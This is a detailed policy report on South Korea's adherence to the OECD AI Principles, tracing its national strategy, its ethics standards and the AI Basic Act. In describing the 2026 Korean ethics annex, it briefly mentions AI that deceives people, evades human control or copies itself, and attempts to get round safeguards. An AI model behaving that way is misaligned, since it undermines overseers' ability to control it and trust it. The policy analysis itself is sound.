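# South Korea's adherence to the OECD AI Principles

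## What the Recommendation asks of Korea, and how Korea came to adhere

The OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence is an international standard for how governments, companies and other organisations should develop and use AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body that now has 38 member countries, adopted it on 22 May 2019. It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. Its core is a set of ten short items known as the OECD AI Principles. Five set out values for everyone involved with AI, and the other five advise governments on policy. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the same text. The OECD has since revised the Recommendation twice, on 8 November 2023 and 3 May 2024.

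South Korea accepted the Recommendation on the day the OECD adopted it, and has been what the OECD calls an Adherent since. A Korean official chaired both the expert group that scoped the text and the committee that sent it to ministers. Korea has since written a national AI strategy, two sets of ethics principles and a framework law, the AI Basic Act. Adherence commits a government to less than the term implies, and whether these measures fulfil the Recommendation depends first on what that commitment is.

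### A commitment without a penalty

Article 5 of the OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), allows the organisation to take decisions, which bind its members, or make recommendations to them. Both come from the Council, where every member has a seat. The AI text is a recommendation. The notes to the current version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explain that recommendations "are not legally binding" but "represent a political commitment to the principles they contain", and that the OECD expects Adherents to "do their best to implement them". The notes to the original 2019 text said that recommendations had "great moral force" and that Adherents would do their "utmost". Both passages are standard text for OECD recommendations, so the milder current wording does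 not indicate a change of view about AI.

A government that falls short of the Recommendation faces no penalty. *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023), by the Brazilian think tank Instituto Talanoa, notes that OECD instruments carry no sanctions and rely only on peer pressure, as governments compare their performance with one another's. *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2003), a tax-law article, says members only have to examine whether the recommended measures are opportune. By that standard, Korea could study the AI principles, reject half of them and still meet its duty. The OECD's own standard of best efforts is higher, and it is fairer to apply that one to Korea because Korea helped adopt the text on the OECD's terms.

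When it announced the principles, the OECD (2019) defended their non-binding form by pointing to its Privacy Guidelines, which are also non-binding and underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* (2024), a post on its AI policy site, adds that a non-binding text lets each government fit the principles to its own circumstances at a pace it can manage, while adoption remains a strong commitment to implement them. This is a reasonable case for soft law, but the same flexibility makes failure hard to prove, because a government can usually describe a gap as a local adaptation.

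### How a member becomes an Adherent

Under Article 6 of the OECD Convention, the Council makes recommendations by mutual agreement of all the members. A member that disagrees can abstain without blocking the recommendation, which then applies only to the other members. The Convention requires each member to complete its own constitutional procedures before a decision applies to it, but sets no such condition for recommendations. Korea therefore ratified nothing to adhere, and it needed neither a signature nor a vote in the National Assembly.

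According to the notes to the 2019 text, members that do not intend to implement a recommendation usually abstain, although no legal rule requires them to. Korea did not abstain. The OECD's *2019 Ministerial Council Statement* (2019) lists the Republic of Korea among the countries whose ministers and representatives met on 22 and 23 May, and records that the OECD's members adopted the Recommendation. The original text also includes a table of Adherents, which lists Korea in the column for members.

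No member's adherence depended on a signing ceremony, although two phrases from that week could suggest otherwise. The OECD's press release said that all 36 of its members at the time and six other countries had "signed up" to the principles, and *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted* (2019), by the Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD, mentions a "signing ceremony" without saying who signed what. Non-members do have to opt in, because the Convention does not apply to them, and the Recommendation invites them to do so.

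The same rule covers the revisions. The OECD (2024) counted 46 Adherents in December 2023, made up of its 38 members and eight other countries. When it announced the May 2024 revision, the OECD (2024) counted 47, now including the European Union. The addition of the European Union accounts for the increase, which suggests that no member, Korea included, had dropped out.

### The ten principles, and who has to act on them

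In their current wording, the principles come to this:

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: everyone with a stake in AI should steer it towards outcomes that benefit people and the planet, including less inequality.
- 1.2, the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: those who build or run AI should respect these throughout a system's life and keep safeguards such as human oversight.
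- 1.3, transparency and explainability: those who build or run AI should make people aware that they are dealing with it, and give them the means to understand and challenge what it produces.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly and without unreasonable risk, in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.
- 1.5, accountability: those who build or run AI should answer for how it works, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks at every phase.
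- 2.1, research and development: governments should consider long-term public investment in trustworthy AI, open data and open-source tools, and encourage private investment too.
- 2.2, an AI ecosystem: governments should foster access to the data, computing power, networks and know-how that AI depends on.
- 2.3, the policy environment: governments should help trustworthy AI move from research into use, for instance through controlled testing, and adapt their rules as they go.
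- 2.4, skills and jobs: governments should equip people to use AI and work for a fair transition for workers whose jobs it changes.
- 2.5, international co-operation: governments should work together on the principles, on technical standards and on comparable indicators of AI.

The Council recommends that Korea, as an Adherent, "promote and implement" principles 1.1 to 1.5 and carry out 2.1 to 2.5 both at home and in its dealings with other countries, with particular attention to smaller firms. It asks companies and other "AI actors" to implement only 1.1 to 1.5, each according to its role. An AI actor is any organisation or individual that plays an active part in an AI system's life cycle, from design to retirement. A Korean hospital that runs a diagnostic system is therefore an AI actor, as are the firm that trained the system and a ministry that uses AI to sort benefit claims.

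Korea's role on the values is thus largely to get other people to behave in certain ways. The Council leaves the means open, so Korea could use a statute, a voluntary code or a purchasing rule. Under 2.1 to 2.5 the government itself has to act, but the wording is mild. Governments "should consider" public investment in research, and they should review and adapt their regulatory frameworks "as appropriate". The wording on workers is firmer, since governments "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition, through training and support for people whom AI displaces. The Recommendation sets no budget figure or deadline for governments and does not require them to pass a law. The formal duty to report to the Council on implementation falls on the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, not on Korea.

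### What counts as an AI system

All of this applies only to things that meet the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the Council rewrote in November 2023. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 wording | 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" |
| What the system does | can "make" its outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
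| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| What the outputs influence | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| How systems differ | levels of autonomy | levels of autonomy, and of adaptiveness after deployment |

The most visible change was the word "content", which made clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The change to objectives was more fundamental, because "human-defined" objectives fitted chatbots poorly. A chatbot's developers do not write down a goal for each reply, and much of its behaviour comes from patterns in its training data. The OECD also wanted the definition to reflect that some systems keep changing after release, and it replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match other international texts.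 The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the new definition. Korea wrote its first ethics standards in December 2020, when the 2019 wording still applied. It passed the AI Basic Act, which has its own definition, a year after the change.

### What changed in May 2024

The second revision changed the principles themselves. An OECD review of the first five years had found that they were fit for purpose overall but needed updating, mainly because of generative AI.

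Some of the changes are plain additions, such as the reference to environmental sustainability in Principle 1.1. Principle 1.2, formerly headed "Human-centred values and fairness", now also covers misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI, with a proviso for freedom of expression. Its text on safeguards replaces a capacity for "human determination" with "human agency and oversight", and now also covers deliberate or accidental misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. Principle 1.4 now calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The heading of Principle 2.3 now includes "interoperable", and the principle asks governments to co-operate within and across jurisdictions so that their different rules can work together.

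The 2024 revision added detail to the transparency principle (1.3), but the ability to challenge an AI system's output was already in the 2019 text. The OECD's summary describes the change as clarifying what information AI actors should provide, and the new text mentions a system's limitations and the sources of its data. In the 2019 version, people could challenge an outcome based on plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The Council has now put the explanation and the challenge in separate clauses. The plain explanation is newly qualified by "where feasible and useful", while the information people need for a challenge is not. A Korean text that lets people contest an AI system's output is therefore consistent with the Recommendation, but it is not evidence that Korea was following the 2024 revision.

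In 2019, the principles covered traceability and risk management under 1.4, with safety. The Council has since moved both to 1.5, on accountability, and expanded them. Older Korean documents are therefore likely to place record-keeping and risk controls under safety. AI actors should now also adopt responsible business conduct, which includes working with their suppliers and users to address risks. The listed risks now include those to labour rights and intellectual property. The OECD has turned this into due diligence guidance for companies on responsible AI, which it has also published in Korean.

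### Korea's part in the text

Korea joined the OECD on 12 December 1996, as its 29th member. Its part in the AI principles began in Paris in May 2018, when the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, agreed to form an expert group. OpenGov Asia, drawing on a press release from Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), reported that the committee's chair, Min Wonki, would also head the group. The ministry described the future recommendations as not legally binding but something to fulfil as "a matter of social responsibility".

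The group had over 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. The OECD lists Min as its chair, with the title of Vice-Minister at MSIT, along with two other Koreans, one from the ministry and one from the National Information Society Agency, a state body. That gave Korea three government seats, as many as the United States and more than any other country. Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and DeepMind also had members. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The committee then drafted the Recommendation from the group's final document and approved it at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Two months later ministers adopted it at a meeting chaired by the Slovak Republic, with Canada and Korea as vice-chairs.

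Korean accounts emphasize the country's part in this, and South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as a "pivotal role" in the adoption of the principles. In 2020, the journalist Jo's *Korea Joins as Founding Member of the World's First AI International Consortium* credited Min with leading the adoption. The two chairmanships were the most important ones before the text reached ministers. But a chair runs the discussion, and every OECD member has to agree or abstain. None of these accounts identifies a sentence in the Recommendation that Korea proposed or a dispute that Min settled. It is safe to conclude only that Korea knew the text from chairing the discussions and had no reason to be surprised by its contents.

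Korea stayed involved after 2019. In 2021 it supported an OECD event on putting the principles into practice, held alongside that year's ministerial meeting. In its summary, the OECD (2021) thanks the Korean government for "generous support" but doesn't give a sum. Korea's Vice Minister Cho opened the session and proposed topics including how to make national AI rules interoperable across the world. Kyunghee Song, who headed MSIT's AI policy bureau, warned that rules which ignore technological change could burden small firms and fragment markets. Interoperability was added to principle 2.3 three years later, but many other governments also wanted this, and no evidence links the wording to Korea. *Korea is leading an exemplary AI transition. Here's how*, an undated post on the OECD's AI policy site, repeats much of Song's presentation. A disclaimer attributes the post's opinions to its authors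 alone, so the title is not the OECD's assessment. In June 2026 Korea was again a vice-chair of the ministerial meeting, alongside New Zealand, and the OECD (2026) reports that the meeting adopted a new recommendation on quantum technologies.

Korea has said much less about the May 2024 revision. Korean-language searches found no government statement on it, though they may have missed one among the ministries' press releases. The nearest thing is the Korea-OECD Digital Society Initiative, a plan for a permanent network between Korea and the other members, which Digital Policy Alert's *Launched Korea-OECD Digital Society Initiative* (2024) dates to 20 May, seventeen days after the revision. The lack of a statement matters little for Korea's status, since adherence needs no announcement, but it means that any sign of the 2024 changes has to come from the content of later Korean documents.

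### Three checks for judging adherence

No tribunal rules on whether a government has followed an OECD recommendation, and one would struggle to apply phrases like "as appropriate". A reader can still ask three questions about each step Korea has taken.

It is easy to check whether a Korean text mentions the OECD. A mention shows that the drafters had the Recommendation in mind and were content to be associated with it, but the lack of one shows much less, because a government can implement a principle without citing its source.

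To check whether a Korean text matches the ten principles, the reader has to compare it with the version in force when Korea wrote it. A document from December 2020 can't fairly be faulted for leaving out misinformation, which the principles did not yet cover, but one from August 2026 can. A match does not prove that the OECD was the source, because the G20's principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which Korea also helped to develop, cover much of the same ground.

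Whether Korea has carried out the Recommendation depends on the money it has spent, the duties it has in force, and the officials who check on them. Evidence is thinnest on this question, and much of it comes from the Korean government itself. Even the OECD's public database of AI policies, OECD.AI, relies largely on what national officials submit. Implementation still matters most, because people may not benefit from a rule until it is enforced. For example, a clause that lets people contest an AI system's output matches principle 1.3 as soon as Korea publishes it, but it doesn't help a rejected loan applicant until the bank has to respond.

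## Writing the principles into national strategy and ethics standards

Korea's cabinet finalised a national AI strategy in December 2019, seven months after the OECD adopted the Recommendation. The English edition, the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), sets three main targets for 2030: raising Korea from tenth to third in the world for digital competitiveness, raising it from thirtieth to the top ten for quality of life, and generating economic gains from AI of up to 455 trillion won (about US$390 billion at the time). The strategy has nine parts and 100 tasks, and the last part covers both ethics and cybersecurity. It aims to raise Korea's world ranking in cybersecurity, but its goal for ethics is only to reach a "global level", which it gives no way to measure.

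In the ethics chapter, the government promised to write an ethics code in 2020 consistent with global norms and to help prepare follow-up measures to the OECD Recommendation. The chapter plainly draws on the Recommendation. One table gives the headings of all ten OECD principles, while the ethics texts of the United States, China, Japan, Britain and the EU get a line or two each. But the annex that assigns tasks to ministries has an entry for the ethics code and none for the OECD follow-up, so it made no ministry responsible for the follow-up.

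### How the strategy serves the policy recommendations

The strategy covers four of the five policy recommendations in some depth. On research (2.1), the government planned to spend about 1 trillion won on AI chips over ten years and listed explainable AI among its research goals. On the AI ecosystem (2.2), it promised to open up public data by 2021 and to provide computing power to 800 organisations, four times as many as before, through a state platform called AI Hub. It also planned vouchers to help companies buy AI products.

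For the policy environment (2.3), Korea relied on its regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets firms try out products that existing law would block. By November 2019 the sandbox for information technology had approved 40 cases, 30 of which needed a change in the law before they could become permanent. The sandbox resembles the controlled testing that the OECD recommends. The government also adopted a general rule of "approve first, regulate later", which goes beyond the OECD text.

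The plans for workers (2.4) were the most concrete. The government wanted new technologies to make up 15% of vocational training by 2022, up from 4%, and was raising unemployment benefit from 50% to 60% of average pay. International co-operation (2.5) received the least attention. Apart from the line about the OECD follow-up, the task list includes an "AI Olympics" for start-ups and a plan to obtain data from developing countries through aid projects.

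It is unclear how much of this Korea owes to the OECD. The undated post on the OECD's AI policy site describes Korea's digital strategies as "closely related" to the five recommendations and goes through the recommendations with examples. But Korea had an AI research strategy in May 2018 and a data strategy a month later, before the Recommendation existed, and would probably have bought computing power and trained engineers without it. The ethics code is more likely to show OECD influence, because Korea's main earlier attempt, a 2018 charter and set of guidelines, covered "intelligent information" technologies in general rather than AI specifically.

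### The 2020 ethics standards

MSIT and KISDI, the state research institute that worked with it on the code, began in April 2020 by having a group of ethics specialists compare existing principles from Korea and abroad. Experts then commented for three months, but the public had less than three weeks. Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* reports that the draft came out on 27 November, with a hearing on 7 December and a 15 December deadline for comments. The final version followed on 23 December.

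That day's press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020), mentions the OECD Recommendation before any other international text and says that Korea took a leading part in it. The ministry attached the full text of the standards, which does not mention the OECD.

The ethics standards take "humanity" as their highest value and derive three principles from it: human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. Ten requirements put the principles into practice. The table compares the standards with the 2019 version of the OECD text.

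| Korean requirement | Nearest OECD principle | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 1.2 | Close: covers rights, freedoms and democratic values |
| Privacy | 1.2 | Close |
| Respect for diversity | 1.1 and 1.2 | Close, and more specific: lists grounds of bias such as sex, age, disability, region and religion |
| No harm | 1.4 | Partial: mainly a rule against using AI in order to hurt people |
| Public benefit | 1.1 | Close, with a Korean addition on public education |
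| Solidarity | 1.1 | Loose: relations between social groups, and care for future generations |
| Data management | 1.2 and 1.4 | Partial: data quality and bias, but nothing on tracing data |
| Accountability | 1.5 | Thin: asks only that developers, providers and users know who is responsible |
| Safety | 1.4 | Close: users should be able to control a system that clearly goes wrong |
| Transparency | 1.3 | Half: notice and explanation, but no way to challenge a result |

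Every OECD value has at least one Korean counterpart. The OECD's *HUMAN-CENTERED NATIONAL GUIDELINES FOR AI ETHICS*, an entry on OECD.AI, lists only four of the five values for the standards, omitting inclusive growth (1.1). This seems too strict given the standards' requirements on public benefit and solidarity.

The Korean standards omit three details of the OECD's 2019 text, the most serious of which concerns transparency. Under the Korean standards, a bank that uses AI to assess loans should tell applicants so, warn them of the risks and try to explain how the system works. Under the OECD text, a rejected applicant should also be able to contest the outcome. The Korean standards also leave out traceability, meaning records that let someone reconstruct how a system reached its result. They don't mention the natural environment either, although OECD principle 1.1 includes benefits for the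 planet as well as for people.

Korea's standards also add to the OECD principles. An appendix explains that AI is a means for human ends, but that the standards do not endorse "human species-centrism" or assume an AI that can feel or is aware of itself. The preface says the standards aim not to hold back AI research or industry, or to put unfair burdens on companies that pursue legitimate profit. Korea put this reassurance to industry in the ethics text itself, while the OECD encourages innovation mostly in its advice to governments.

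Some of the wording is closer to European sources. The guidelines that an EU expert group published in April 2019 have headings for privacy and data governance and for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Korea's requirements on data management and diversity resemble these more than any of the OECD's five headings. The press release also mentions the EU, so the drafters probably used several international texts, including the OECD's.

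### Checklists, a forum and sector guidelines

The text of the 2020 standards describes them as a moral and voluntary code, so their effect depended on whether anyone used them. To encourage their use, the government included ethics education, a checklist and a public forum in the strategy for trustworthy AI it adopted in May 2021. In February 2022 MSIT announced the forum, where people from different parts of society discuss AI ethics. MSIT and KISDI also produced a draft checklist that developers and others can use to check their own work against the standards. A draft guide to developing trustworthy AI, written with the Telecommunications Technology Association, an industry standards body, came out the same year. Guidelines for particular sectors followed in April 2023.

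This was a sensible sequence, because a hospital or a chatbot company can't readily apply a principle such as "solidarity" until someone translates it into practical steps for their work. However, there is little evidence that organisations used the tools. Neither MSIT nor KISDI appears to have published a count of the companies that completed the checklist, or an example of a product that changed because of it. Several large companies adopted their own principles after the standards came out, including the internet company Naver in February 2021 and the mobile carrier SK Telecom that May. SK Telecom also developed a checklist for its products. But the trend began before the standards, as Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, had published an ethics charter in 2018 and Samsung had followed in 2019.

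A chatbot scandal probably did more to change behaviour than the government's ethics standards. Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, went online in December 2020, the month the standards were issued. It soon made discriminatory remarks and disclosed personal data. The standards covered both bias and privacy but were not enforceable. In April 2021, Korea's privacy regulator fined the developer, ScatterLab, under the existing data protection law for training the chatbot on people's messages without proper consent. ScatterLab announced its own ethics principles the following year.

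In July 2024 the trade ministry's standards agency also issued an AI ethics checklist, with ten headings of its own, including "convenience" and "autonomy". The Korea Times' *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist* (2024) called it the country's first national one, although the MSIT checklist was two years older.

In November 2025 the interior ministry announced six AI ethics principles for the public sector, with more than 90 items for officials to check. According to Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025), the ministry still planned to consult before finalising them. The principles fill a gap in Korea's adherence to the OECD text, under which public bodies that run AI systems are also AI actors. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that MSIT wanted a single national text, partly because the relationship between Korea's various AI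 guidelines had become unclear.

### The AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028

Before that text was ready, the government updated its policy programme with the National AI Strategy Committee and Ministry of Science and ICT's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), published that February. The plan has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries. Much of it falls under the same OECD headings as the 2019 strategy, especially research, data and computing power, but it improves on that strategy by giving the recommendations a responsible ministry and a deadline. Of the recommendations, 266 fall due in 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, for example, is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, by the end of 2028. That target is easier to check than a promise to "foster" an ecosystem. For international co-operation, the plan's summary lists APEC, the United Nations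 and the AI summits as places where Korea should promote its own agenda.

### The 2026 ethics principles

A group of outside experts worked on the new ethics text from December 2025 to April 2026. The draft that MSIT and KISDI published in May had three values and six principles, none of them headed "accountability", the subject of OECD principle 1.5. After a public consultation of almost six weeks, the ministry presented a final draft on 14 August with seven principles, including accountability. MLex's *South Korea unveils final draft of national AI ethics principles* (2026) reports that the ministry wanted to account for newer developments such as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and AI in robots and other machines.

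The final text, the Government of the Republic of Korea's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), is dated 21 August. It sets out three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles (human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency). The government issued the principles under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, and ministries are to base their own ethics guidelines on them. The principles are voluntary, and the text states that they have no legal force.

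The 2026 principles do not name the OECD, but they use the term "AI actor", in English as well as Korean, and define it by a role in the AI life cycle, much as the OECD does. UNESCO's recommendation also uses the term, so its use does not show where the drafters got it. Comparing the principles with the OECD's additions of May 2024, which were more than two years old by then, is more useful. An annex to the Korean text explains each principle and suggests what providers, users and the government should do, so the table separates it from the main text.

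| OECD addition of 2024 | Main text | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental sustainability (1.1) | Part of a core value, but not one of the seven principles | Nothing specific |
| Disinformation (1.2) | AI should not distort public opinion | Mentions false information produced on a large scale |
| Human agency and oversight (1.2) | People should be able to intervene when necessary | Different roles for providers, users and government |
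| Misuse and unintended uses (1.2) | Covered under safety and reliability | Adds attempts to get round safeguards |
| Limits of a system (1.3) | Covered | Providers should share them with one another |
| Sources of data (1.3) | Absent | Providers should give the source of copyrighted and other protected material |
| Override, repair or safe decommissioning (1.4) | Only the general point about intervention | Means to restrict or stop a system |
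| Intellectual property and labour rights (1.5) | Absent | Intellectual property only |

Most of the additions therefore appear somewhere, a clear advance on the 2020 standards. The treatment of disinformation lacks the OECD's proviso for freedom of expression, though this matters less in a voluntary text than in a law. The annex goes beyond the OECD's wording on safety by discussing AI that deceives people, evades human control or copies itself. Some of the overlap may not come from the 2024 revision, since the 2020 standards already called for users to be able to control a faulty system, and disinformation and copyright were being debated in Korea by 2026 regardless of what the OECD had written.

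The annex also corrects the main defect of the 2020 standards. It says that people seriously affected by an AI-assisted decision should get enough explanation to object or ask for a review, and that providers should set up a procedure for this. It asks providers to keep records of important decisions and changes, which goes some way towards traceability. But the annex comes with a warning not to read it as adding new duties. The loan applicant has more protection on paper than in 2020, but that protection appears only in the explanatory notes to a voluntary code.

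### Objections to the 2026 principles

Critics have focused on this weakness. In the Korea Times article *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Choi Kyoung-jin, director of a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, describes the principles as a declaration of values with no sanctions for ignoring them. Choi wants industries and companies to write more concrete codes for their own services. An unnamed industry official told the paper that the principles have little practical effect because AI companies have to do most of what they cover anyway. That may be true of large developers, but is less convincing for the many smaller organisations that buy AI systems and have no ethics staff.

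Kakao had the opposite worry, that a voluntary text might have too much effect. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* reports that Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the company, objected at the August seminar to the disclosure of training data under the transparency principle. Kim feared that the principles would influence lawmakers, who had not yet settled the issue. The fear had some basis, since Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly, told the same seminar that legislation would support the principles. In the final text, disclosure appears only in the annex and covers only protected material, though it is unclear whether Kakao's objection contributed to this. Developers may find the Action Plan's approach easier to accept. Where no market exists for a type of work, they could train on it first and pay later, unless the owner has opted out.

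Choi Woo-seok, the MSIT official in charge of AI safety and trust, responded to fears of regulation by telling the seminar that further rules will be unnecessary if people follow the principles properly. This is a reasonable argument for a voluntary code, but it only works if the ministry can tell whether people are following it. The ministry plans to put the principles into practice through explanatory guides, teaching materials and another round of self-assessment checklists. Unless it also collects the checklist results, it will have no better evidence of compliance than it had for the 2020 standards.

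## Writing the principles into law: the AI Basic Act

Korea needed more than four years and two parliaments to pass the AI Basic Act. It had promised a basic legal framework for AI in its 2019 strategy, and MSIT assigned the drafting to the National Information Society Agency, which had also been represented in the OECD's expert group. A parliamentary subcommittee approved a merged bill in February 2023, but it lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in 2024. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) attributes the bill's failure largely to a clause that repeated the strategy's rule of allowing products first and regulating them later. Civil society groups opposed the clause, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it.

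The next Assembly left the clause out. Its science committee merged 19 new bills in November 2024, and the full Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December. Members knew the text had problems. The chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee argued for passing it and amending any unfinished parts later. According to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, the ministry responded to disagreement over the law's scope by saying that further legislation could follow.

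The Assembly approved the first amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describes it as a merger of nine bills, intended mainly to give new bodies and programmes a legal basis. The government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026, and the Act came into force two days later.

The official English translation of the amended law, which lists the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) as the responsible ministry, has six chapters. Chapter III, the longest, supports the OECD's policy recommendations with articles on research support (13), training data (15), small firms (17), international co-operation (22) and test facilities (24). It also has an article on securing AI professionals (21), but no heading mentions workers whose jobs AI replaces, although the OECD's wording on them is unusually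 firm. While the bills were pending, the digital rights group Jinbonet and three other organisations raised the risk of job losses in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024). They said KB Kookmin Bank had dismissed 240 advisers at once after introducing an AI service.

### A definition drawn from both OECD versions

Jinbonet and its partners also asked the Assembly for a definition of AI compatible with the OECD's. Most of the bills defined AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning and judgement, which the groups said would cover old translation software. The Act kept that definition for "artificial intelligence", but Article 2 also defines an "AI system" in words much closer to the OECD's. The table uses the translation of the original Act by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence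 and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

| Element | OECD 2019 | OECD 2023 | AI Basic Act | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "machine-based" | "machine-based" | "AI-based" | Neither |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "a given objective" | 2019, without "human-defined" |
| What it does | can "make" outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers results" | 2023 |
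| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | 2019 |
| Environments | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "real and virtual" | 2019 |
| Variation | autonomy | autonomy, and adaptiveness after deployment | "autonomy and adaptability" | 2023 |

The drafters must have known the 2023 definition, or something based on it, because the Act's definition includes inference and adaptability and the 2019 text does not. The older-looking phrases are weaker evidence, and one of them depends on the translator. FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* also has "real" environments, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* has "physical". The absence of "content" from the list of outputs matters little, because the list is open-ended and Article 2 defines generative AI separately. The phrase "AI-based" is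 a bigger difference, because it refers back to the broad definition of AI that the civil society groups disliked.

Searches found no Assembly review report or ministry paper that names the OECD as the source of the definition. The next place to look would be the science committee's August 2024 review report on the bills. The wording may equally have come through the EU's AI Act, which uses the OECD's 2023 definition, since Park describes the Korean law as a less stringent version of the EU's. Park traces the term "high-impact AI" to a Canadian bill that has since lapsed.

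### What the Act requires under each OECD value

Many of the Act's duties apply only to high-impact AI. A system is high-impact only if it is likely to significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, criminal investigations that use biometric data, hiring, lending, public services and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add others by decree.

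| OECD principle | Main articles of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth and well-being | 1 (purpose), 17-2 (help with the cost of AI products), 27 (ethics principles) |
| 1.2 Human rights and fairness | 34 (human oversight), 35 (impact assessment) |
| 1.3 Transparency | 3 (basic principles), 31 (notice and labels), 34 (explanation) |
| 1.4 Safety | 32 (the largest systems), 34 (risk management) |
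| 1.5 Accountability | 33 (checking whether AI is high-impact), 34 (records), 36 (domestic representatives) |

On inclusive growth (1.1), the Act sets aims and provides support more than it imposes duties. Article 1 lists human dignity, quality of life and national competitiveness as aims. Edaily reported in *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) that new provisions to support people who are vulnerable in their use of AI took effect on 21 July 2026. No article heading mentions the environment, which Korea has left to the voluntary ethics principles it issued under Article 27.

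For human rights (1.2), Article 34 obliges companies that provide high-impact AI to have people oversee it. Under Article 35, they "shall endeavor" to assess its effects on fundamental rights in advance, but face no order or fine if they do not. Government bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment. From 28 February 2027, a separate law will require public bodies that use AI to carry out assessments themselves.

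The Act is most specific about transparency (1.3). Under Article 31, companies must tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and label the output of generative AI. The enforcement decree, which sets the detailed rules, lets them give the advance notice in a contract, in a manual or on packaging. A logo on the screen is enough for content that stays inside a service. Content that users download or share needs either a mark that people can perceive or a machine-readable mark with a visible or audible notice. For realistic fakes of sound, images or video, only a mark that people can perceive is sufficient. These rules fit the OECD principle and may also help against disinformation. But the Act regulates businesses, and Park notes that private individuals make most deepfakes.

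The rules on explanation are weaker. According to the Vietnamese legal site phapluatphattrien.vn, a basic principle of the Act is that affected people should get a clear explanation where this is technically and reasonably possible. Article 34 requires companies to plan how they will explain a high-impact system's results, main criteria and training data, as far as is technically feasible. These limits are compatible with the OECD text, which has had a similar qualification since 2024.

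For safety (1.4), Article 32 covers only the most powerful systems. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations in training, and a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious harm. Companies must manage the risks throughout the system's life, monitor accidents and report to MSIT. No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote in 2026. Park also questions the use of training computation as the measure, because much of models' ability now comes from the computing power they use while answering. For high-impact AI, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, and MSIT's guidelines add error detection and a kill switch. The kill switch corresponds to the OECD's 2024 wording on overriding unsafe systems, but the statute does not require it.

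On accountability (1.5), Article 34 requires companies to keep documents that show what they did to make high-impact AI safe and trustworthy. An inspector could use these to check compliance, but the OECD's idea of traceability also covers the data and decisions behind a particular result. Kim (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service was still calling in November for records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. Under Article 36, foreign companies with nobody in Korea to answer for them must appoint a representative if they pass any of several thresholds, such as 10 billion won in AI revenue or an average of a million Korean users.

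### Whom the Act binds, and the penalties

These duties fall on "AI business operators", meaning companies and public bodies that develop and provide AI, or that use it to provide products or services. On a plain reading, this would include an employer that screens job applicants with software it has bought, but MSIT's guidelines treat that employer as a "user" to avoid burdening every industry that uses AI. Park explains that under EU law, the software's developer and the employer both have duties to protect the applicant, whereas under MSIT's reading, the developer and any reseller have duties to protect the employer, and the applicant is left largely unprotected.

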